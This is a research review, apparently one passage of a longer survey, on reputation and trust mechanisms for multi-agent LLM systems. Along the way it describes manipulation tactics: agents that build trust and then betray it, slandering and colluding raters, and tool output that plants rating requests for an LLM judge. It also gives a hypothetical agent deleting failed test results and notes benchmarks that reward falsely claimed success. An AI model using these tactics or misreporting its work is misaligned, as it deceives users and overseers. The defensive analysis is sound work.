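The separate record matters because an average can hide a betrayal. An agent with 50 good answers and one lie still has a Beta score of 0.96. If MiniRep detects the lie, it restricts the agent for the next three tasks, however good its earlier answers were.

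#### MiniRep's results

Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods. Three were simple: a majority vote of all ten agents, a vote of seven random agents, and weights based on a single score for past quality. The other four were reputation systems:

- the Beta formula
- EigenTrust, which gives more weight to ratings from trusted agents
- TrueSkill, which ranks players of online games
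- Babylon, an open-source reputation score

The ten LLM agents came from a pool built on seven models of different ability, and three of the ten agents were malicious. Each test had 100 tasks and 112 attack conditions, which differed in the type of attack, the mix of models and which agents were malicious. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Test | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
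|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| GoEmotions (labelling emotions), exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep's clearest success was on MATH, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. But its lead was almost as large without attacks. Attacks lowered its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 4.9 for the Beta formula, the best of the other methods under attack. MiniRep therefore seems better than the other methods at choosing good answers, but not much better at resisting attacks.

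Its advantage may come mainly from its first step, examining the current answers before combining them, which the other methods did not do. The main comparison tests complete systems, so it does not measure how much the record of suspicious behaviour contributed.

The best test of that record is an attack by agents that first build a good reputation. On HumanEval Pro, MiniRep beat every other method in five of eight such conditions, by only one to three tasks out of 100, and tied for first in two. The agents answered without reading one another's messages, so the experiments did not test whether a liar could persuade honest agents to change their answers.

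### When no reliable outcome arrives

Credibility scores can't improve unless someone can tell whether the team was right. A wrong reward does more harm than a missing one, which leaves the old scores in place. When the judge approves a liar's answer, the liar gains credibility and has more influence over the next answer.

MiniRep doesn't need an answer key because it uses estimated quality both to combine answers and to update reputations. The estimate depends partly on agreement between agents, so it works best when most of them are honest and competent. If nine agents share a misconception and the tenth is right, agreement counts against the tenth. The small verifier model might correct for this on an easy problem, but would be less likely to on a question that nine larger models got wrong.

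Neither system can replace a reliable check, but a group may not need to check every task. It could thoroughly verify a random sample and update reputations only after those tasks. An adversary that could not predict which tasks would be checked would risk exposure with every lie.

### Ratings that fade

Many encounters have no correct answer to check against, so the only evidence is what the participants report. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a public service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards.

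A rating *s* runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). The rater also chooses a weight *w*, for example 1 after using a tool and 0.5 after only inspecting it. Cairn keeps a good count and a bad count, both of which halve every three days. Each new rating adds *w* × *s* to the good count and *w* × (1 − *s*) to the bad count. Cairn puts these counts into the Beta formula to get an average, then calculates:

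confidence = (good + bad) / (good + bad + 3)

score = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

The second line moves the average closer to 0.5 when there is little evidence, so one hostile rating cannot do much harm. The table shows what happens to a newcomer that receives several ratings of 0 at once, all with full weight.

| Ratings of 0 | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
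| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Reporting the confidence lets a reader tell an unrated agent from a mediocre one, which a plain Beta score cannot do. When an agent asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out anything with a confidence below 0.3.

### How many hostile raters a score can withstand

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method in simulations and averaged the results over 100 runs. The simulated agents followed fixed rules and were not LLMs.

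| Type | Its work | Its ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Correct only for its own clique | 1 for its clique, 0 for outsiders |
| Camouflaged | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

With truthful raters, the method worked well. The final scores of faulty agents differed from their true accuracy by an average of only 0.017. The method also caught 95% of camouflaged agents during the simulation, and the rest when the simulation ran longer. Fading old ratings helps because an agent cannot rely for long on good ratings from before it began misbehaving.

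Dishonest raters had little effect while they were a minority. As slanderers approached half the population, the share of honest agents that the system wrongly flagged rose suddenly to almost 100%. When agents chose partners at random, the system could detect colluders only while they were a minority.

The failure is so abrupt because the same raters judge every honest agent, which makes all the honest agents' averages fall below the colluders' at about the same time. Suppose a share *h* of raters is honest and the rest are colluders. An honest agent receives 1 from honest raters and 0 from colluders, so its average is about *h*. A colluder receives 1 from other colluders and 0 from honest raters, so its average is about 1 − *h*. With 60% honest raters, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and any threshold between them separates the groups. At 50% the averages are equal, and below that the colluders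 score higher.

The limit on a single rating does not prevent this, because hostile raters can keep submitting ratings. The formula also gives no extra weight to raters that have been accurate before, and a slanderer can claim full weight for every rating. A credibility-scoring team can survive a hostile majority because its reward comes from a judge outside the team, but Cairn relies only on its raters.

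An agent can also try to manipulate the LLM that an honest rater uses as a judge. Cairn can automatically rate tools used in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by giving a small LLM an excerpt of each tool's output. Whoever controls the tool could therefore put a request for a high rating in that output. Cairn instructs the judge to give such attempts a 0, but an LLM judge may not always recognise them.

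Even without an attack, shared scores may measure something other than reliability. Chard and colleagues had an LLM, Gemma-4-31B, rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent's average rating had almost no correlation with its karma, the site's own measure of reputation (*r* = 0.02), or with its upvotes (*r* = 0.03). They conclude that karma measures popularity and is almost useless as a measure of trustworthiness. That conclusion depends on how well the LLM's ratings measure trustworthiness. A second LLM, Claude Sonnet, gave similar ratings (*r* = 0.85), but the two could share biases.

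### How exclusion destroys evidence

If everyone avoids an agent because of its bad score, it receives no new ratings, so the evidence against it stops growing.

Chard and colleagues compared three ways for simulated agents to choose a partner, and measured how well the system then detected persistent liars. Their measure, the F1 score, combines precision (the share of flagged agents that really are liars) and recall (the share of liars that the system flags):

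F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 1 when the system flags every liar and nobody else, and close to 0 when either precision or recall is very low.

| How agents choose a partner | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With a probability proportional to its score | 0.94 |
| Only if its score is at least 0.5 and its confidence at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

If every flag was correct, an F1 of 0.07 means the system found fewer than 4% of the liars. The F1 was this low even though both persistent liars and honest agents give truthful ratings.

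These simulations used 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula, so a single rating of 0 gives a newcomer a score of 0.47 and a confidence of 0.17. These values are low enough for the filter to exclude the newcomer, but one rating is far too little evidence to call it a liar. The filter then prevents the encounters that would show whether it is one. The filter also excludes honest newcomers, because their confidence is 0 until somebody tries them.

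F1 measures only how well the system identifies liars, so a low score does not necessarily mean that users suffered more harm. A strict filter might still lead to fewer wrong answers, because a liar that nobody uses cannot deceive anyone. But the community learns little about the agents it excludes and may be shutting out good ones.

#### How a flagged agent returns

Because Cairn's ratings fade, exclusion is not permanent. Suppose an agent receives ten ratings of 0 at once and then none at all.

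| Days since the ratings | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

After 12 days, a flagged agent looks almost like a newcomer. In the simulations where agents chose partners in proportion to their scores, flagged agents received little work at first. As the evidence faded, they got more work, failed again, and were flagged again.

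This decay gives a second chance to a tool whose owner has repaired it, but it also lets an agent that keeps lying deceive new users each time its score recovers. A shorter half-life would let repaired tools return sooner but would protect users for less time. Keeping a separate record of serious misconduct that fades more slowly, somewhat as MiniRep does, might balance these aims better than using one half-life for everything.

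An agent that searches Cairn by task may also miss the warnings. When Chard and colleagues tested the search function on 218 tools and data sources, the right one appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72% otherwise. Finding no bad reviews in the results is therefore weak evidence that a tool or data source is safe.

### Making honesty more profitable

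An alternative to detecting dishonest agents is to make dishonesty unprofitable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ev-Trust*, designed a market in which trust affects both how often an agent gets work and how much it earns.

Each customer chooses the provider it trusts most, and pays more if that trust exceeds a threshold. The provider can refuse a customer it distrusts. Otherwise, it delivers good work, poor work or a fraudulent result. Both sides then update their trust in each other, so hostile customers can also lose access to the market.

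A customer's trust in a provider combines its own experience with the opinions of neighbours it trusts. Each opinion counts in proportion to the customer's trust in the neighbour:

indirect trust = average of (trust in neighbour × neighbour's trust in provider)

If the customer trusts a neighbour at 0.9 and that neighbour trusts the provider at 0.8, the neighbour contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying the two values reduces the influence of unreliable neighbours, but it also makes unfamiliar providers look worse than they are. If the customer trusts every neighbour at 0.6 and they all trust the provider completely, the provider gets only 0.6.

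Wang and colleagues show that honest service is stable, in the sense that a small group of cheats cannot spread, when customers do better by being honest too and:

*α* × *r* × *ΔΨ* > *c* − *δ*

The right side is what a provider saves by cheating, where *c* is the cost of good work and *δ* is the cost of fraud, including any penalty. The left side is the value of a good reputation. It depends on the higher price (*r*), how much a good reputation raises the chance of being chosen (*ΔΨ*), and how much the provider values future business (*α*).

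In a sample transaction in the paper, *r* is $15 and *c* is $5. Suppose fraud costs $1, so cheating saves $4. If a good reputation raises a provider's chance of being chosen by 40 percentage points, *α* has to be more than 4/6, or about 0.67, for the provider to stay honest. If false or noisy ratings reduce that advantage to 10 points, *α* has to be more than 2.67, which means the provider would have to care much more about the future.

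The theorem takes *ΔΨ* as given, but hostile raters try to lower it. If they make honest and fraudulent providers look alike, *ΔΨ* falls to zero and the condition fails whenever fraud is cheaper than good work. Ev-Trust can therefore reward honesty only while its ratings are accurate enough to distinguish honest providers from fraudulent ones.

#### Ev-Trust in a simulated market

Wang and colleagues tested Ev-Trust over 100 rounds with 100 agents running on GPT-5 Nano. Some agents had instructions to cheat or to give good providers bad ratings. The table shows the share of all interactions that involved each type of bad agent, so lower is better. The ICFP method uses payments to encourage truthful ratings.

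| Method | Customers who reverse their ratings | Providers who turn to fraud | Providers of poor work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ev-Trust | 3.1% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| EigenTrust | 30.4% | 12.9% | 10.1% |
| Beta | 24.1% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| ICFP | 10.9% | 23.0% | 11.8% |

Ev-Trust was best at excluding dishonest raters and fraudulent providers, but two of the other methods did better against providers of poor work. Ev-Trust did well against dishonest raters partly because it rated customers, which the Beta and ICFP versions did not do.

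With Ev-Trust, the share of successful tasks fell from 91.3% when malicious agents made up 10% of the population to 86.2% when they made up 40%. Ev-Trust also recovered after malicious agents equal to 30% of the population joined the market. None of these tests gave hostile agents a majority, the condition under which Cairn's ratings failed.

The agents may also have had an easy choice. In the sample transaction, the provider's profile lists expected payoffs of $27.78 for good work, $20.83 for poor work and $17.58 for fraud. If providers normally see such figures, they can arrive at honest work just by picking the largest number. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about whether LLM agents can work out for themselves that honest work is the most profitable.

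Ev-Trust also lowers its trust in a provider whose latest reply differs greatly from the average of its past replies, since a sudden change may be a sign of fraud. But replies also change with the topic, so a provider that answers a cooking question after ten programming questions could look suspicious even if all its answers are good. An apparently later version of *Ev-Trust* allows for the normal variation in a provider's replies. It reports about 60% less participation by malicious agents and 50% less fraud than the methods it was compared with in tests on factual questions.

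## Trust that depends on the skill or topic

Even honest, accurate ratings can mislead if they combine different kinds of work. Suppose an agent gets 90% of coding tasks right and 20% of translations. On an even mix of the two, its score is 55%, which is too low for a client who needs code and too high for one who needs a translation. The score also depends on the mix. If nine in ten of the agent's jobs are coding, the score rises to 83%, even though the agent translates no better.

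In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) imagine a client who needs a security audit of a contract that handles $10 million. Agent A has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. Agent B has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%. A Beta score for all their work favours A, by 0.92 to 0.86. But A has done only ten security tasks, and automated scanners alone checked them, while experts reviewed B's audits. Chishti and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a framework that keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of work and gives more weight to stricter checks.

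### Competence and honesty

A low score may mean that an agent is bad at the work or that it is dishonest. An agent that fails four out of five translations wastes its clients' time, but it can do much more damage if it delivers the failures as finished work instead of admitting them. Yet *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that agent benchmarks give the same score to a run that fails but claims success as to one that fails and admits it.

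Some ratings measure honesty instead of competence. In the simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers running on GPT-4o choose a product's actual quality and its advertised quality. A product gets a thumbs-up if it is at least as good as advertised. A poor product advertised as poor therefore gets a good rating, and a thumbs-down indicates a false claim.

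The difference matters when evidence from one skill is used to judge another. Poor translations are weak evidence of how well an agent codes. But an agent that faked test results in a coding job might also invent a source in a research job, so evidence of dishonesty should probably count across more skills. Dishonesty may still depend on the situation, as it did in Avalon, where players' conduct varied with the roles they drew.

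### Borrowing evidence from related skills

Xia and Wang (June 2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, define skill-conditional trust, *R*(*i* | *k*), as the trust to place in agent *i* for a task that requires skill *k*. Its ideal value is the agent's true success rate at that skill, which must be estimated from past tasks. The study covers only tasks whose results a program can check, so false ratings do not arise.

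Separate records leave less evidence for each skill. Xia and Wang make up for this by borrowing evidence from related skills, at a discount:

trust = (successes at the skill + *β* × successes at related skills) / (tasks at the skill + *β* × tasks at related skills)

The weight *β* is between 0 and 1 and works like the discount on a witness's testimony. Suppose an agent has succeeded at one of two tasks in Splitwise, an app for sharing expenses, and at 18 of 20 tasks in Venmo, a payment app.

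| *β* | Trust for Splitwise tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.86 |

At 0, the agent's Venmo record has no effect. Giving every skill a weight of 1, related or not, produces a single global score.

#### When skill-conditional trust helps

Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills, representing each agent as a set of success rates rather than an LLM. They measured regret, the average gap between the true success rate of the best agent for a task and that of the agent chosen.

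Borrowing helped most when agents had very different abilities, evidence was scarce and the skills were related. With one past task per agent and skill, it reduced regret from 0.176, the result for separate records, to 0.107. In other conditions, simpler methods did as well or better:

- If all agents have similar abilities, a global score is good enough.
- If there is plenty of evidence for each skill, separate records need no help.
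- If the skills are unrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight makes choices slightly worse. Xia and Wang avoided this by setting the weight according to how strongly the skills correlated across agents.

They then analysed published logs of 14 LLM agents on AppWorld, a benchmark with tasks in seven apps. Each agent paired an older model (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeekCoder or Llama 3 70B) with one of four designs for the surrounding software. The best agent for phone tasks ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The best agents for Venmo and Spotify both ran on GPT-4o but used different software, so a reputation for the model alone would not have shown the difference between them.

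| Choice of agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The best single agent for everything | 48.8% |
| The best agent for each app | 54.2% |
| The best agent for each task | 79.8% |

Choosing an agent according to the app raised the score by 4.1 percentage points over using one agent, on a measure that gives partial credit. The gain was only 1 point on a harder set of tasks.

Even these gains may be overestimates, because Xia and Wang picked the best agent for each app and measured its success on the same logs. With about 24 tasks per app, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, so some of the agents they picked were probably lucky. The gain was larger (6 to 9 points) in subsets with only 9 to 12 tasks per app, and smallest in the harder set, which had about 48. Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to differences in how closely the skills correlate, but luck would produce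 it too. Choosing agents on half of the logs and testing them on the other half would help show how much of the gain is due to luck.

### Earning trust on easy work and spending it elsewhere

Borrowing also lets an agent gain trust for work it cannot do. Suppose an attacker has completed one note-taking task and has never tried a phone task. With *β* at 0.1, its trust for phone tasks is:

(0 + 0.1 × 1) / (0 + 0.1 × 1) = 1

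The weight cancels out, so the attacker gets a perfect score and ranks above an honest agent that succeeded in 22 of 24 phone tasks. When Xia and Wang added such an attacker to the AppWorld data, regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The attacker's record in note-taking was genuine, so verifying it would not have prevented this.

Limiting the number of easy tasks an agent can count does not help either, because a single easy task is enough. Basing the weight on the correlation between skills also fails, because ability at notes and phone tasks really did correlate among the honest agents (0.86). The only defence that worked in Xia and Wang's tests was to borrow nothing for an agent that has never tried the skill in question. This reduced regret to 0 again, but it also removes borrowing for honest agents new to a skill, who need it most.

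An attacker can get past this rule by trying one phone task and failing. It then needs 64 perfect note-taking tasks to win phone work, because these count as 6.4 successes and raise its trust to 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. Xia and Wang tried up to 64 easy tasks, which was not enough for attackers with two or more failures. By the same formula, an attacker with two failures would reach 0.86 with 128 easy tasks.

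The attack takes so little work because the formula is a plain average, which gives a perfect score for one success out of one. The Beta formula would be harder to exploit. With the same discount, one easy task would give the attacker a score of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and reaching 0.9 would take 80 easy tasks. Xia and Wang did not test the Beta formula.

### Weighting ratings by the rater's standing

When no program can check the work, a system needs ratings, and it has to decide whose ratings to believe. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, developed a method for file-sharing networks, where some peers (the computers in the network) offered fake files. The basic version works as follows:

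1. Each peer counts the good files it got from every other peer and subtracts the bad ones. Negative totals become 0.
2. It divides each total by the sum of them all. Every peer therefore has one unit of trust to distribute, however many ratings it submits.
3. All peers start with equal standing. A peer's new standing is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the standing of the peer that gave it.
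4. The system repeats step 3 until the standings stop changing.

For example, suppose agents A and B each give three-quarters of their trust to C and a quarter to D. C gives all its trust to A, and D gives all its trust to B.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After round 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After round 2, and from then on | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

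A and B each have one rater that trusts them completely. A's rater, C, has three times the standing of B's rater, D, so A ends up with three times B's standing.

A group of liars could still trust only one another and keep their standing within the group. To prevent this, EigenTrust gives a fixed share of trust in every round to a few peers known to be reliable, such as the network's founders. In simulations where peers followed fixed rules and 40% of them were malicious and praised one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it.

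EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide good files are also likely to rate others honestly. Kamvar and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by adding "spies", who provided good files but gave high ratings to peers that provided fakes. With spies, the attackers needed to provide about 400 good files to get 5,000 fakes downloaded, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed good files with fakes. The spies in effect gained trust through one skill, providing files, and used it in another, rating peers.

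*EigenBench* (2025) applies EigenTrust to language models that judge how well one another's answers reflect a set of values. There too, a model that gives good answers gains influence as a judge. Another approach estimates a model's reliability as a judge separately from the quality of its answers. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) ranked 45 models by weighting 18 LLM judges according to their estimated reliability, and this ranking did at least as well as one that weighted the judges equally.

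### One layer of trust or several

A single EigenTrust score can also carry trust from one topic to another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues simulated this in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (June 2026), using rule-following agents and five topics. The attackers first did good work in code generation and praised one another, then did bad work in code review and security.

| How clients chose an agent | Attack success |
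|---|---|
| At random | 21.8% |
| One EigenTrust score for all topics | 37.6% |
| A separate EigenTrust score for each topic | 21.6% |
| Coupled scores with penalties | 2.9% |
| Coupled scores without penalties | 33.3% |

Using one score for all topics was worse than choosing at random, because it directed clients to attackers with good records in code generation. EigenTrust itself was working properly, since it reduced the success rate of a simpler attack within one topic from 14.1% to 3.9%. Separate scores for each topic stopped trust from carrying over between topics, but did no better than choosing at random.

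The coupled version, MG-EigenTrust, keeps a score for each topic, but an agent with a good record in one topic gets a head start in another. The head start is larger if the topics are similar and smaller if the agent's conduct varies between them. It also depends on a deposit, which the agent can lose on verified evidence of fraud.

These penalties provided most of the protection. Without them, attacks succeeded more often than with separate scores, so coupling alone brought back much of the original problem. Removing the adjustment for similarity or for inconsistent conduct made almost no difference, though code generation and code review may be too similar to test the similarity adjustment properly. Zhang and colleagues did not try separate scores with penalties, which might have worked as well as coupled ones.

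Coupling scores across topics gave honest newcomers to a topic a higher initial reputation, 0.0146 compared with 0.0019 under separate scores. But MG-EigenTrust wrongly flagged 55% of honest agents. Zhang and colleagues say that a real system would need a better threshold and a way to appeal.

The penalties also depend on proof of bad work. When only a quarter of bad jobs produced such proof, attacking became slightly profitable, though attacks succeeded only 8.7% of the time, still far below the rate under random choice.

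### TrustFlow's reputation vectors

Keeping a separate score for each topic requires a fixed list of topics, and some work belongs to several. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) instead gives each agent a reputation vector of 384 numbers. An embedding model converts the agents' descriptions and the content of their interactions into such vectors, so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The direction of an agent's reputation vector shows the agent's expertise, and the vector's length shows how much reputation the agent has accumulated.

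When one agent uses another, it passes on some of its reputation, mainly the part relevant to their interaction. Suppose each agent's reputation is a vector of two numbers, one for finance and one for medicine, and agent A's is (0.9, 0.1). A can pass on (0.9, 0) if it consults agent B about finance, but only (0, 0.1) if it consults B about medicine. The system repeats these transfers until the vectors settle. To find an agent for a user's request, it compares the request's vector with the agents' reputation vectors.

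Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow in March 2026 on 50 constructed agent profiles in eight fields, with ten search requests. On average, 78% of the top five results were in the right field. The paper's highest figure, 98%, comes from a version with more interaction data and a different transfer rule, and agents whose secondary field matched the request were also counted as correct.

None of the four attacks lowered the 78% precision by more than 4 points, which is equivalent to two of the 50 search results. The most damaging attack used two fake medical agents that boosted each other and contacted other medical agents. It did the most damage because their interactions were on the right topic. A ring of five finance agents that endorsed one another raised precision by 2 points, which suggests that differences of this size mean little.

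The measure also tests relevance more than trustworthiness, because a malicious medical agent returned for a medical request still counts as correct. Malicious agents did rank in the bottom 30% for total reputation, which is better evidence of resistance. It is unclear how much the transfers helped, since each vector starts from the agent's own published content and Seliuchenko reports no comparison with a search of the descriptions alone.

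### From agents to claims

A score for each skill, or a vector, still describes the agent rather than its individual claims. Suppose 95% of the flaws a security auditor reported in the past were real, and it now reports 20 more. Based on its record, about one of them is probably false, but there is no way to tell which from the score, because all 20 get the same 95%.

Per-claim trust is confidence in one claim, as distinct from an opinion of the speaker. A reader needs it when an auditor with a poor record reports a flaw and attaches a test that anyone can run to confirm it. The reader can then accept that report while still doubting the auditor's others. Tracking narrower skills would not make this possible, because a record for one type of flaw would still average over past reports of that type, and would rest on fewer of them.

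## Claims linked to their evidence

An accusation can also carry something to check. Suppose agents A, B, C and D share a software project. B deletes the results of some failed tests. D notices the deletion in the project's change log and tells C, who tells A. A could store what it heard as an evidence-linked claim with six parts:

| Part | A's record |
|---|---|
| Statement | B deleted 12 failed tests from the results file |
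| Speaker | C |
| Original witness | D |
| Pointer to the evidence | Entry 417 of the change log |
| Time | Deleted at 14:02, reported to A at 14:30 |
| A's confidence | 0.4, log not yet opened |

The confidence is A's alone, and another agent could assign the same claim a confidence of 0.9. The speaker and the witness need separate entries because C saw nothing itself.

A could instead lower its score for B and keep only the result, "B: 0.3".

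| | "B: 0.3" | The claim record |
|---|---|---|
| **Check** | There is nothing to look up | A opens entry 417 and sees which account made the change |
| **Dispute** | B can only object that the score is too low | B can show that another agent was using its account at 14:02 |
| **Withdraw** | Nobody can tell how much of the score to undo | A deletes this claim and keeps the others |

Withdrawal is the hardest of these to do with a score. A Beta score of 0.3 could come from 2 good and 6 bad encounters, or from 5 good and 13 bad. If 6 of the bad reports are based on one corrupted log, the correct score is 0.75 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. With claim records, A can find every claim that points to that log and recalculate.

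Scores are still useful because an agent choosing among 1,000 suppliers can't read every claim about each one. A system can compute a score from the records and keep the records for disputes.

Current agent software seldom keeps all of this. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that systems often log sources or tool calls, but few link these logs to individual claims or track a claim from one agent to the next. A record can also lose parts as agents retell it. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this loss with five checks on each agent's output. The output must be valid structured data containing a claim, and its support status, source, evidence and list of earlier holders must all match what the agent received. A false claim can pass all five checks because they test only whether the agent copied the record accurately.

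### The speaker and the claim

Suppose C has lied in half of its past reports, but the change log belongs to the project's operator and neither B nor C can edit it. If entry 417 shows B's account deleting the tests, A can assign the claim a probability of 0.95 without trusting C any more than before. C's record matters mainly because C may have left something out, such as an instruction from the operator to delete those tests.

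Now suppose that D, whose past reports were all accurate, tells A that B deleted the tests but gives no log entry, file or time. D's record is A's only reason to suspect B. A can't tell if D has made an honest mistake or has spent months earning trust for this one lie. A could reasonably watch B more closely and ask D for evidence, but removing B from the project would be premature.

### How LLMs weigh an accusation

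*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much accusations without such evidence change a model's beliefs. LLM agents running on seven open-weight models played 200 games of Werewolf, in which two players were secretly wolves and the other five tried to identify them through discussion. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. Its labels matched human labels on 144 of 150 messages.

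For each message, the model under test took the position of a surviving village-side player. It read the game so far and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). Then it read the message and reported how far its belief about each player had moved. Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of 29 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, and ran a smaller test on six frontier models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

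The table shows the change in suspicion of the accused player, depending on who the accuser really was and whether the model already trusted the accuser.

| Accuser | All open-weight models | Open-weight, 30 billion parameters or more | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager, trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 | +0.63 |
| Wolf, trusted | +0.96 | +1.00 | +0.81 |
| Villager, distrusted | +0.33 | +0.10 | −0.46 |
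| Wolf, distrusted | +0.14 | −0.12 | −0.62 |

The wording mattered too. When the accuser was a villager, a direct accusation moved open-weight models by 0.98 and a tentative suspicion by 0.49.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models accept accusations from trusted players without considering that those players may be mistaken or lying. The near-equal figures for trusted villagers and trusted wolves don't show this by themselves. A model that trusts two players equally can't tell which is the wolf, so it should react to both the same way. Any mistake came earlier, when the model decided to trust the wolf. The figures do show how much a wolf gains by earning trust, since its false accusations then work about as well as a villager's true ones.

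The results for distrusted accusers are better evidence of poor reasoning. Wolves seldom accuse each other, so an accusation from a likely wolf is some evidence that the accused is innocent. Frontier models became less suspicious of the accused, but open-weight models on average still became more suspicious. They also became less suspicious of the distrusted accuser, as if accusing someone were a sign of honesty. The larger open-weight models did not make this second mistake.

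Players in Werewolf argue from one another's talk and votes, and have no change log to check. The study therefore can't show whether a checkable log from a distrusted agent would persuade a model more than an unsupported claim from a trusted one. Attaching such a log to half the messages would test this.

### Scoring messages as well as agents

A system can also assess each message before an agent reads it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called A-Trust that checks for six faults: factual error, inconsistent logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear expression and poor writing.

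A-Trust judges a message by a language model's attention to it, rather than by asking the model for its opinion. Attention is the set of weights a model assigns to the words it has read, and different parts of the model assign them differently. He and colleagues found that faulty messages produced different patterns of attention in Llama 3.1 8B than sound ones did. They used a set of more than 20,000 messages to train one simple classifier for each type of fault. If any classifier's score exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message.

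The system also keeps a timestamped record of each agent's scores and blocked messages. It removes any agent that had more than 80% of its messages blocked over the last 20 questions.

In small teams of Llama 3.1 8B agents, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack, the task and how the agents were connected. Asking an LLM to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%. On questions that the team answered correctly without an attack, A-Trust blocked 7% to 10% of messages and raised the team's error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. The agent records identified every malicious agent without flagging any honest ones. On maths problems with the agents in a chain, one attack raised the error rate from 47.6% to 69.8%, and removing the malicious agent lowered it to 52.8%.

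A-Trust's perfect detection of agents was measured on attackers that misbehaved all the time, so it is less impressive than it looks. Suppose an agent lies in one message out of five, and A-Trust blocks 85% of lies and 8% of honest messages. It would then block about 23% of the agent's messages, far below the 80% needed to remove the agent. He et al. discuss agents that build trust before attacking and expect the message filter to stop them, but they did not test this.

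A-Trust is also weakest at judging whether a message is true, which matters most for an accusation. "B deleted 12 failed tests" is clear, relevant, consistent and grammatical whether or not it is true. The classifier for factual errors caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of acceptable ones, while the other five wrongly flagged 2% to 10%. He and colleagues therefore added an outside check for doubtful cases, using Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google Search. A web search can settle a claim about physics, but it won't find a record of what B did to a private file. To check that, the system would have to follow a pointer to the log.

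### Three witnesses or one

Suppose one agent in five is the adversary, so before hearing anything A gives B a 20% chance of being guilty. A witness accuses a guilty agent 75% of the time and an innocent one 25% of the time, which makes an accusation three times likelier if B is guilty. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt by this ratio:

odds after the report = odds before × 3

The odds start at 1 to 4. One report raises them to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or 43%.

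| Reports A receives | Each from an independent observation | All repeating one observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% |

If C, E and F each tell A that B deleted the tests, the three messages look the same in both columns, but their provenance differs. If all three records name D as the witness and point to entry 417, A should count them as one observation. If A keeps no provenance and treats the messages as independent, it will be 87% sure when it should be 43% sure.

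Provenance matters just as much when a claim passes through several agents. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows a method from the study of hadith, the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, in which scholars assess each person who passed a saying down. It grades every AI agent in the chain that relayed a claim, and treats chains as corroborating each other only if they are independent.

#### Silence and shared errors

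The calculation depends on the share of adversaries and the reliability of witnesses, which A rarely knows. It also leaves out the agents that said nothing. If E was watching the file too and did not accuse B, that silence is three times as likely if B is innocent (75%) as if B is guilty (25%). This cancels D's accusation and returns the probability to 20%. A group that records only accusations will therefore tend to overestimate guilt.

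Witnesses can also make the same mistake without copying each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors if they share a developer or base architecture, and that highly accurate models do so as well. Three agents that run on the same model may all misread an unusual log entry in the same way.

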